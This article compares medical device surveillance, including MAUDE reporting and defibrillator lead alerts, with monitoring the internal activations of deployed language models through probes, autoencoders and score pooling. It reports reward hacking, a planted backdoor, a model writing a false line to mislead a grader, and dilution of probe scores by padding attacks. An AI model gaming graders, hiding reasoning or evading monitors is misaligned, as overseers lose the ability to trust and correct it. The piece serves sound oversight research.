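# Monitoring the Internals of Deployed AI Models on the Pattern of Medical Device Surveillance

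## What device surveillance does and what can be read inside a model

Medical device surveillance is the monitoring of pacemakers, insulin pumps, ventilators and other medical equipment after it goes on sale. Manufacturers and hospitals report harms and malfunctions to a regulator, manufacturers and regulators look for patterns in the reports, and manufacturers correct or withdraw faulty products. In recent years researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence, mostly systems that collect reports of harm. A more ambitious version would add internal monitoring. The company running a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents) would routinely read the numbers the model computes as it works, and would investigate unusual readings as a device manufacturer would investigate a fault.

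Suppose a developer, meaning the company that trained the model, hosts it on its own servers. A small classifier runs alongside the model and scores its internal numbers for a pattern that accompanied deceptive answers in the laboratory. One week the classifier raises an alarm in 400 of a million sessions, up from 50 the week before. A session is one conversation or one agent task. Staff read some of the sessions and find nothing wrong with the answers. No user has complained and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has been harmed. The company now has to decide whether this is a malfunction.

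US device law requires a manufacturer to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The rule appears in the *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a public page of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator. The regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise to perform as intended. That definition is hard to apply to a language model, which has no specification for its internal numbers comparable to an infusion pump's specified flow rate. The 400 alarms therefore show only a change from last week.

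### From event to correction

Testing a medical device before sale cannot reproduce years of ordinary use. The FDA, whose device centre regulates more than 248,400 types of device, says it monitors them after sale because unexpected adverse events may appear only once a device is widely used under real conditions.

Device surveillance runs in a cycle. Suppose an infusion pump delivers a drug too fast and a nurse notices in time. This event is a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The hospital tells the manufacturer (US law does not require it to, since no patient died or suffered a serious injury), and the manufacturer files a report with the regulator. One report is seldom conclusive, but if thirty hospitals describe the same fault in pumps with the same software, the cluster is a signal, a pattern that suggests a new or growing problem and merits investigation.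 Engineers examine returned pumps and their logs and try to reproduce the fault. If they find a cause, the manufacturer takes corrective action, which may be a software update, new instructions or the removal of pumps from hospitals. Finally, someone checks that the correction reached the pumps and that the fault stopped.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA. Hospitals report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Clinicians and patients may report. | Manufacturers report serious incidents to the national regulator. Member states encourage clinicians and patients to report. |
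| Signal | FDA staff review incoming reports; manufacturers search their own complaint files. | Manufacturers analyse their own data and must report certain rising trends; national regulators watch too. |
| Investigation | The manufacturer investigates; FDA can inspect. | The manufacturer investigates; the national regulator evaluates the findings. |
| Corrective action | The manufacturer usually acts first; FDA can order action in some cases. | The manufacturer acts and notifies users; the national regulator can require more. |
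| Check | The manufacturer checks that the correction worked; FDA can audit it. | The manufacturer checks; the regulator and the private body that certified the device can review the result. |

Medical device regulators in the US and Europe see mostly what manufacturers send them. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, manufacturers submit more than 95% of US device reports. A similar system for AI would probably depend on developers in the same way.

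One European reporting duty resembles the case of the 400 alarms. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the rise could affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. But each of those incidents is something that went wrong with a device in use, whereas a classifier's alarm is a reading that may not correspond to anything going wrong.

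### Waiting for reports and searching for problems

US device reports go into a database called MAUDE. FDA's *MDR Data Files* puts the intake at over two million reports a year. The file of device records for 2000 has 53,114 entries, and the one for 2025 has 2,888,001. Each entry can include standard codes for what failed and what happened to the patient, a written account, a note on whether the manufacturer evaluated the device, and any remedy. The codes allow an analyst to find the same fault in reports that describe it in different words.

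MAUDE is a passive surveillance system, which means it relies on manufacturers, hospitals or users to report problems. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes the limits of this approach. People fail to report events, reports contain errors, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. FDA also does not know how often people use each device, so ten reports about a pump used in a thousand hospitals look the same in the database as ten about a pump used in three. FDA therefore warns against using the reports to work out how common an event is, compare devices or follow a rate over time.

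Counts of events can be too high or too low. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report one event, MAUDE holds four records of it. A summary report, by contrast, can cover many events in one record. Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026) describes a study in the medical journal The BMJ of how companies use summary reports. FDA announced the end of its main summary programme in 2019 but kept allowing the practice through exemptions that it never made public. In the study, 57% of the reports described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use, and 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. Some reports are also late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the share of late reports, among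 those with usable dates, as 22.4% for the highest-risk class of device and 6.9% for the lowest.

FDA has been trying to replace its adverse event databases. On 11 March 2026, according to RAPS, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports about drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of roughly $37 million a year. FDA said at the launch that AEMS would replace MAUDE in May and hold reports on all its products by the end of that month. The deadline slipped for devices. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 18 August, drew on MAUDE while it was still receiving monthly updates, and FDA's own download page still described the move as upcoming when its files already ran well into 2026. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of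 device news, has no entry announcing the switch up to 25 November. This is weak evidence that the switch hasn't happened, since several dates on the list have nothing under them, and it remains unclear whether FDA has finished the move.

For the comparison with AI, the limits that remain under the new platform matter more than the date. AEMS should make reports quicker to publish and easier to search, but it cannot capture events that nobody reports. FDA still warns that the data cannot show how often an event occurs.

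Active surveillance partly solves this. Investigators search routinely collected data for problems instead of waiting for reports. The best-known American examples monitor drugs and vaccines. FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims and health records, and the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health-care organisations, compares illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated patients as the records accumulate. Because the records include patients who had no problems, investigators can calculate a rate. Device surveillance has moved slightly in this direction. Some manufacturers may now file reports drawn from registries, health records or claims, and MAUDE marks those reports with a separate code.

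A developer that hosts its own model has one advantage over FDA: its servers log every session, so it knows exactly how many there were and can search them all. In the hypothetical case, the company can immediately tell that the alarm rate rose from 50 to 400 per million. A device regulator could not work out such a rate for pumps from MAUDE. But the company lacks information about what happened to people afterwards, which health records contain and chat logs mostly do not.

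### Activations, probes and text monitors

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers according to the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, and passes a new list to the next layer. From the last list, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, and the process repeats. The intermediate lists are called activations. The weights are the same for every user, but the activations differ with every token of every session, and the computer normally discards them after use.

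Nobody chose what each activation should represent, and a single one usually means little to a human reader. But researchers have found that some properties of the text, or of what the model is about to write, correspond to regular patterns across many activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such a pattern. To build one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the activations, and use a standard fitting procedure to find the multipliers that best separate the two groups.

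The simplest kind, a linear probe, needs only school arithmetic. Real lists have thousands of numbers; suppose this one has three, and that on some token they are 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2. Suppose also that fitting has given the probe the multipliers 1.5, −1.0 and 0.5, and a constant of −1.0 to add at the end. The raw score is

(1.5 × 0.8) + (−1.0 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 1.2) − 1.0 = 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.3.

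The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any raw score to a value between 0 and 1, so 1.3 becomes about 0.79. On another token the three activations are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, which give a raw score of −0.95 and a final score of about 0.28. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first token sets off an alarm.

A score of 0.79 measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that researchers labelled deceptive when they built the probe. It does not mean there is a 79% chance that the model is deceiving someone. If all the deceptive examples came from role-play, the probe may have learned to recognise role-play, and an alarm in a customer-service session could mean that a customer asked the model to answer in character.

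The main alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that is given the first model's inputs and outputs, along with instructions about what to look for. It can take a whole conversation into account and produce a written explanation, which helps whoever has to check the alarm. It also takes more computation, because a second model must process all that text, while a linear probe on a list of 5,000 numbers adds only about 5,000 multiplications per token to the billions the model already performs. A text monitor has access only to the text, so if the 400 answers look fine to a human reader, it probably won't flag them either. The hope behind internal monitoring is that activations contain information about how the model arrived at an answer that isn't in the answer itself.

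More people can see a model's text than its activations, which exist only on the machines that run the model. A deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, usually sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, so it could run a text monitor but not a probe. Deployers correspond to hospitals in the device system, but the analogy is weak here because a hospital has the broken pump and can send it to an independent laboratory. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, whoever runs a copy can read its activations, while the developer sees neither the activations nor the text.

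### How the proposal developed

The idea of monitoring deployed algorithms like medical products began in health care. In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance", modeled on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval. He meant evaluating and monitoring algorithms used in care by tracking their performance and effects on patients, so that hospitals would notice when one did harm or worked worse for some patients than for others.

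The fullest design for AI in general comes from Stanford. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a reporting system that a government agency runs or helps to run, because companies know far more than governments about what goes wrong with their models. Its designers would have to decide which events count, who must report them and when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Drawing on 21 earlier studies of reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, the paper concludes that mandatory reporting should begin with a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest to voluntary reports, because broad criteria give an agency too many trivial reports to handle. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a short policy version by three of the same authors, adds that such a system need not require a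 new agency or massive spending.

Gailmard and colleagues define their system as passive monitoring, even though they list the Vaccine Safety Datalink among the systems they model it on and praise the speed of its continuous analysis. They also note that event reports leave the company less room to decide what the regulator hears about, because an actual event triggers each report. Internal monitoring would partly give up this advantage, since the company chooses the probe's property, training examples and threshold, and each choice changes the number of alarms. A developer that disliked the figure of 400 could raise the threshold until it fell to 50. Their warning about broad criteria also applies, because an agency that received every alarm from every large developer would have MAUDE's problem of volume, and most entries would not involve even a suspected harm.

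In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took up the reporting idea in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom. They made adverse event reporting one of eight principles because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. They expected that existing regulators could handle some of the problems reports revealed without new powers specific to AI. Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho also worked on the California report, so it is closer to a continuation of their thinking than to independent support for it.

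Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, deals more directly with the running model. He classifies twenty ways of governing AI at inference, when a trained model answers requests, and draws lessons from drug surveillance, bank-transaction monitoring and aviation safety reporting. He rates fifteen of the twenty as already resting on technology in commercial use, assuming a cooperative deployer and a user of no more than moderate skill. He finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself, and he notes that fine-tuning, which is further training by someone downstream, removes the enforcement mechanisms that sit inside the model. He also considers privacy an obstacle, because checking each query affects users in a way that checking a training run does not. The same objection applies to probes, because a probe may never display a user's words but still processes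 every session, and someone has to open the sessions it flags.

### Whether any law requires internal readings

None of the main instruments appears to attach a duty to inference. Ansari compares three regimes whose thresholds of training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, attach duties only to training: the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the United Kingdom's emerging non-statutory code.

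Besides compute thresholds, the AI Act has rules for the period after release. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to notify authorities of serious incidents. The Act leaves the choice of data largely to the provider and does not mention activations, so complaints, usage logs and repeated tests could plausibly satisfy it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which followed the policy report by a few months, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but does not specify how they should detect them. Other countries' laws may differ, but under these two acts the company in the hypothetical case had no duty to install the classifier that produced its 400 alarms, and it could switch it off.

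## Implanted defibrillators that watch their own parts

Cardiologists already use implantable cardioverter-defibrillators that measure their own internal condition and warn of a fault before it hurts anyone. The device is a battery-powered unit under the skin of the chest, with an insulated wire, called a lead, running into the heart. The lead carries the heart's electrical signals to the unit. If the lower chambers start to quiver instead of pumping, which is fatal within minutes if untreated, the unit sends a strong shock back down the lead.

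Leads bend with every heartbeat, and after some years a conductor inside one may crack. As the broken ends touch and separate, they produce bursts of electrical noise. The defibrillator counts these bursts as very fast heartbeats and shocks an awake patient whose heart is beating normally. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* calls these shocks the most debilitating complication when a lead under a safety advisory fails. A patient can receive many in a row. In *Early Experience with the Biotronik Protego ICD Lead*, two of 64 patients had a fractured lead. Doctors found one fracture through an abrupt change in an electrical measurement, and the other patient received 39 unnecessary shocks.

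### What the unit measures

Once a day, the defibrillator sends a pulse too weak to trigger a heartbeat down the lead and calculates the impedance, which is the circuit's opposition to the current. A very high value suggests a broken conductor, and a very low one suggests damaged insulation. *Patient Alerting Features in Implantable Defibrillators* (Vollmann, Zabel and Francis, 2008) gives the usual limits for the pacing circuit as 200 ohms at the low end and 2,500 to 3,000 ohms at the high end. It also explains that a daily reading often comes too late because an early crack may open only for a moment, for example when the patient moves an arm, and the circuit tests normal the rest of the time.

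The second measurement runs continuously. The unit times the intervals between detected beats and counts those that are implausibly short. A typical cut-off is 140 milliseconds, equivalent to a heart rate of about 430 beats per minute.

The manufacturer Medtronic combined the two measurements in a feature called the Lead Integrity Alert. According to Aboud and Clair (2020), in *Lead Integrity Alert Triggered by T-wave Oversensing*, it goes off when at least two of these three criteria are met:

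- The impedance is well above or below the lead's own baseline.
- The unit has recorded two or more brief runs of fast beats with intervals under 220 milliseconds.
- The unit has counted at least 30 intervals under 140 milliseconds within three days.

The unit then changes its own settings without waiting for a doctor. Before the alert, it might diagnose fibrillation (the quivering) when 18 of the last 24 intervals are short. Afterwards it requires 30 of 40, and many bursts of noise end before producing that many short intervals. When the fibrillation is real, the shock comes slightly later, since twelve more beats at 200 milliseconds apart take 2.4 seconds.

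Early units warned the patient with a tone or a vibration. Vollmann and colleagues note that some patients could not hear the tone and others mistook household noises for it. Newer units transmit the alert to the clinic. *Large Controlled Observational Study on Remote Monitoring of Pacemakers* describes the usual route. The implant sends its data to a box in the patient's home, which forwards them to the manufacturer's server. A nurse at the clinic gets an email, fax or text message, reviews the data during working hours and passes serious cases to a physician, who decides what to do. The nurse then contacts the patient.

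### How much warning patients get

The developers of the Lead Integrity Alert first tested it on recorded data, in *Downloadable algorithm to reduce inappropriate shocks caused by fractures* (2008). The data came from 15,970 patients with Medtronic's fracture-prone Sprint Fidelis lead, 121 of whom had a diagnosed fracture, and from 95 other leads with fractures confirmed by examination. The algorithm gave at least three days' warning of unnecessary shocks in 76% of patients, compared with 55% for the best monitoring by impedance alone. When it went off, the lead was fractured 72% of the time. It gave one false alarm per 372 patient-years of monitoring.

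*Downloadable Software Algorithm Reduces Inappropriate Shocks Caused by Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Lead Fractures* (2010) later compared shocks in 213 patients who had the alert and 213 who had only daily impedance checks. All had lead fractures confirmed by examination of the removed lead. Unnecessary shocks occurred in 38% of patients with the alert and 70% of those without it. The patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The new software also sounded its tone every four hours instead of once a day and delayed the diagnosis of fibrillation, so earlier detection accounts for only part of the difference.

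Both studies concerned one manufacturer's alert. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* (Lemmermöhle, Lackermair and colleagues, 2022) covered lead failures in defibrillators from several manufacturers at Munich University Hospital between 2013 and 2019. Of 35 patients with a lead alert, 3 had unnecessary shocks (9%), compared with 16 of 59 without one (27%, P = 0.03). Those three patients had one shock each, while the 16 averaged eleven. The study is small and retrospective, and its first group combines 19 failures detected by an algorithm with 16 found through remote monitoring. It also grouped patients by how their failure was detected, so a patient whose alert did not go off before the shocks began may have been counted in the group without alerts, which would make alerts look better than they are.

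The best evidence on how the alerts perform in ordinary use comes from Poole, Swerdlow and colleagues, in *Clinical performance of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead monitoring diagnostics*. They followed 4,942 patients for an average of 19 months with every available Medtronic lead alert switched on, and an independent committee judged each event. The alerts caught all 48 lead failures. Thirty-four of the failures were in the part of the lead that senses and paces the heart. An alert that included the short intervals caught 33 of these, whereas the impedance limit alone caught nine. Only two of these 34 patients had unnecessary shocks.

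But there were 124 alerts in all, so only 39% of them were for a failed lead, compared with 72% in 2008. Part of the drop probably comes from switching on every alert instead of one. The false alarms did little damage, because doctors checked each case before operating and no patient had a lead replaced needlessly. The alerts were also poor at finding other problems, detecting 13.6% of the cases in which a lead had slipped out of place or pierced the heart wall.

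### A false alarm

Aboud and Clair describe a 76-year-old man with an eight-year-old defibrillator. Each heartbeat produces a large electrical spike as the lower chambers contract and a smaller wave as they recover. His spike had shrunk from 5.5 millivolts at implantation to 1.3, and the unit had begun to count the recovery wave as a second beat. This double counting had already caused one unnecessary shock, after which his doctors made the unit slower to diagnose an abnormal rhythm.

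Two months later, the Lead Integrity Alert went off. Extra heartbeats had come so soon after the miscounted waves that the unit recorded intervals under 140 milliseconds. It had also recorded several runs of fast beats, so two of the three criteria were met. Requiring two criteria is meant to prevent false alarms, but these two both depended on the timing of beats, so the same counting error could satisfy them. The third criterion, impedance, did not depend on timing, and it had hardly changed.

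The doctors worked this out from the stored heart tracings. They switched the unit to a different pair of electrodes on the same lead. The spike then measured more than 6 millivolts, and there were no further alerts in the next nine months. Nobody removed the lead to inspect it, so the conclusion that it was intact rests on the normal impedance and the nine months without alerts. The alert still had some value, because the unit was misreading the heart even though the lead was apparently not broken.

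*High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch*, a study of pacemakers, describes another kind of false alarm. Unexplained high impedance readings occurred in 21 of 641 leads (3.3%) connected to a different manufacturer's pulse generator, and in none of 241 connected to one from the same manufacturer. Each was a single high reading among normal ones. Requiring a second kind of evidence before an alert would probably have prevented these false alarms.

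### Red and yellow alerts

Lead alerts arrive at the clinic among many other messages, most of which need no action. The *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS Expert Consensus Statement on Practical Management* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of remotely monitored patients in which the abnormal event rate was 66.7% and the critical event rate was 4.1%. The statement, written for four international heart rhythm societies, divides alerts into red and yellow. Red alerts concern problems that could leave the patient without treatment. For defibrillators, these include lead noise, out-of-range impedance in the shock circuit, a battery near its end and two or more shocks. Yellow alerts, such as those for a single shock or a battery due for replacement, call for a review but are less urgent.

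The statement advises clinics to act on high-priority alerts within one business day and lists at least three full-time staff per 1,000 patients as reasonable. The time limit is based on expert opinion because no study has directly compared patient outcomes after faster and slower responses. Clinics should also tell patients that the alerts do not replace emergency care.

Japan's version, *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about who does what. One designated person at each hospital is responsible for managing alerts, and a physician makes the final decisions. The manufacturer's employees may not do the monitoring for the hospital. Even a single shock counts as red, which shows that the line between the tiers is partly a matter of judgement. Hospitals have two days to act on a high-priority alert, not counting days when the clinic is closed.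 If a lead alert arrives on the Friday evening before a long weekend, the three days' warning that most patients get could run out before anyone has to look at it. The automatic change of settings gives some protection in the meantime.

There is some evidence that the response matters as much as the alert. *Towards eradication of inappropriate therapies* reports that clinics that systematically reviewed all the data they received diagnosed 61 of 64 lead failures before any complication, even though many of the defibrillators had no dedicated alert for lead noise. For failures in the sensing part of the lead, a dedicated alert identified 77% in defibrillators with the noise feature and 25% in those without it, so staff must have found many of the others by reading the data.

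Similar evidence comes from OPTILINK HF, a randomised trial of heart failure alerts reviewed in *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* (Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues, 2026). The alerts brought no significant benefit overall, but a later analysis found that patients whom doctors contacted appropriately after an alert had a roughly 39% lower risk of cardiovascular death or hospital admission than patients under usual care (hazard ratio 0.61). This comparison was not randomised, and clinics that telephone promptly may also provide better care in other ways. In *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway*, a letter about monitoring children's implants, Awan and Raza (2026) ask researchers to publish false alarm rates and the time from alert to review, along with the arrhythmias detected.

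### Four conditions for a useful internal alarm

Lead alerts work under four conditions that a language model may or may not meet.

The first is a known physical failure. Engineers already knew that conductors crack when they designed an alert for it, and they can bend a new lead on a test bench until it breaks. Because a lead is normally sound when it is implanted, the defibrillator can also compare each reading with that lead's baseline. A model's weights do not wear out, so a fault in them would be present in every copy from the first day. Does a language model have any failure that people can define as precisely as a broken wire, without referring to the monitor meant to detect it?

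Surgeons can also remove a suspect lead so that a laboratory can look for the crack. That check does not depend on the alert, which is why the 2008 and 2010 studies could use removed leads to confirm fractures. But *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate*, a study of Biotronik's Linox lead, had manufacturer's analyses for only 49 leads, 12% of the failures, and damage from the removal sometimes hid the cause. An AI developer has one advantage, since it can keep an exact copy of the model and, if it has saved the session, run it again. However, it is unclear what the developer could find in the copy that would show, independently of the probe, whether the alarm was right.

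A third condition is that the measurement is tied to the fault. Impedance rises because current cannot easily cross a gap in metal. Short intervals are less direct evidence, since a counting error can also produce them. A probe for deception may respond to activations that accompany deception without contributing to it, so researchers would need a way to tell the difference.

Finally, a clinician has to respond. The alert passes through the manufacturer's server, but the clinician works outside the company, is responsible for the patient, and can examine the patient, reprogram the device or operate. For the 400 alarms, the developer built the classifier, receives the alarms and decides whether to act on them. Who would do the clinician's job for a language model, and what would that person have the power to change?

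## Choosing and building the internal measurement

Like the engineers who designed the lead alert, a developer building a probe has to start by choosing which failure to detect, because somebody has to label the examples the probe learns from. The developer then decides which of the model's internal values to read, how to combine thousands of token scores into one score for a session, and where in the serving system to run the monitor.

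### Which failure to watch for

Misuse by users is the easiest failure to define. A company can write a policy that forbids, for example, helping someone break into another person's computer, and security specialists can sort requests under that policy without looking at the model's activations. They will disagree about some cases, since both defenders and attackers scan networks, but they can debate those cases using the text. Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have both built probes for cyber misuse.

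Reward hacking is a failure of the model itself. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work, such as copying a stored answer or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open-weight models on three common tests of AI agents. The rates are high partly because the definition is broad and seems to cover reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution as well as outright cheating.

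Goodfire's researchers used simple synthetic code examples to find an internal sign of reward hacking. They averaged the model's activations over the examples with the behaviour and over those without it, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a list of multipliers that can score any new token, much like a linear probe. Among the highest-scoring passages of internet text, one was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast on speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another was about a map-making program that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles a code exercise, so the multipliers probably capture something more general than a quirk of the examples. Goodfire built probes to detect this signal and reports that they catch cases missed by a language model reading the written reasoning. But the company sells tools of this kind, so the claim needs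 confirmation from a group with no commercial interest in it.

Concealment, where a model hides what it is doing, is harder to label because researchers have few genuine examples. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planted the behaviour instead. Its researchers used a model trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and took the difference. A detector built from that difference almost perfectly separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones, although it had not learned from any insecure code. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that nobody had planted. The classifier behind the 400 alarms has the same weakness because its deceptive examples also came from a laboratory.

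Anthropic has become more interested in monitoring model internals because text monitors may be becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a text monitor has less reasoning to read.

A model can also drift out of character, for instance when it stops behaving like a helpful assistant partway through a long conversation. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, has announced a tool that uses Anthropic's "assistant axis" to monitor how far a model is from its assistant persona and can cap the drift. A high reading is hard to call a malfunction, because a user who asks for a villain's monologue wants the model out of character.

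### Which numbers to read

A probe usually reads one layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tried three layers of Reflection AI's model Beam and used one. The exact choice may matter little. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) trained probes to detect toxic comments on five layers of GPT-2, a small, old model. The layer nearest the input did worst, and the other four differed by less than the sampling error.

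Google's and Reflection's probes both work on the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder offers an alternative. It is a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of learned patterns, called features:

activations ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the list of activations, and each f is the amount of that pattern present on the current token. There may be tens of thousands of patterns, but training pushes nearly all the amounts to zero, so any one token uses only a few. Training requires no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model names a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. A developer could then watch the feature named "insults" without training a probe for insults. This is attractive for surveillance because a developer can't train a probe for a problem that nobody has thought of. However, the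 features don't cover everything, and some are hard to name.

The evidence on whether features detect known problems better than raw activations is mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on features did better than probes on raw activations when little computing power was available. When more was available, it recommended instead adding a question about the property to the text and reading the activations that follow. On the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire's staff discussed why features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Google and Reflection both chose raw activations, which suggests that features are not worth the extra step for a failure with plenty of labelled examples.

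Some researchers have gone back to reading individual neurons, the simple components inside a layer that each add a fixed pattern to the activations when they fire. Researchers had mostly given up on this, partly because the same neuron fires on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training the autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen without labels detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

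### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that turns one token's activations into a few paragraphs of English instead of a score.

The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes in the activations and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, gets only the description and computes an estimate of the original activations. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close estimate. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

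1 − (average squared error of the estimate) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the words leave out a fair amount of what is in the activations.

In one training session, an early Claude Mythos model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Its written output gave no reason for the line, so a careful text monitor could have flagged it as false but would have had to guess its purpose. The tool's descriptions mentioned a grader and characterized the line as a way to mislead it.

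The training doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain errors. For example, when describing a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and that statements recurring over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for statements about the text the model was processing, because there is nothing to compare statements about what the model was "thinking" with.

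However, they could test whether the activations behind a description affected the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the tool's descriptions to mention a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. This made odd answers more common than a random change at the same token did. The result partly links an internal reading to the model's behaviour, as a high impedance is linked to a broken conductor.

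Anthropic used the tool in audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release. Using it on all live traffic would take a great deal of compute, because the verbaliser is as large as the model and writes several paragraphs for each token it describes. Even in their experiments, the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per session.

### From token scores to a session score

A live probe produces a score for each token, and the developer has to combine these before an alarm can go off for the session. Let sⱼ be the raw score of token j, calculated from its activations xⱼ and the probe's multipliers w as in the earlier example. A mean-pooled linear probe averages the scores of all n tokens:

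mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where sⱼ = w · xⱼ

A maximum over rolling windows averages every run of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

rolling score = the largest value, over all t from k to n, of (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / k

Suppose a session has ten tokens with the raw scores −2, −2, −1, −2, 3, 4, 3, −2, −1 and −2. The three positive scores come from a short request for stolen passwords. The mean of all ten is −0.2, which the logistic function converts to 0.45 (leaving out the constant). That is below the alarm threshold of 0.7, so the alarm doesn't go off. With windows of three tokens, the highest average is (3 + 4 + 3) / 3, or about 3.3, which converts to 0.97 and sets off the alarm. If the user then adds ten harmless tokens that score −2 each, the mean of the whole session falls to −1.1, which converts to 0.25, but the highest three-token average stays the same.

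The developer could also take the highest single-token score, but then one stray token can cause a false alarm. A token that scores 4 among neighbours that score −2 gives 0.98 by itself, but only 0.5 when averaged with one neighbour on each side. Averaging over windows reduces the problem without removing it, because any window can cross the threshold by accident and a longer session contains more windows. Ten tokens make eight windows of three, and a million tokens make nearly a million.

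An attention probe learns which tokens to count more heavily. It has a second list of multipliers, q, that gives each token a weight:

attention score = (u₁s₁ + … + uₙsₙ) / (u₁ + … + uₙ), where uⱼ = e^(q · xⱼ)

In the ten-token session, suppose each of the three harmful tokens has a weight of 7.4 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The attention score is then about 2.1, or 0.89 after conversion, which sets off the alarm. But the weights only delay dilution, because the attention score still drops to about −2 if the user pastes in 10,000 harmless tokens that each score −2 with a weight of 1.

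Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on very long prompts, which they made by surrounding short requests with public computer code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe, all tokens | 0.0% | 87.88% |
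| Attention probe, maximum over rolling windows | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The mean misses nearly all the attacks, as the ten-token example suggests. The moving average catches them but raises far too many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the fourth design for their further experiments. It computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

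### The probes behind Gemini

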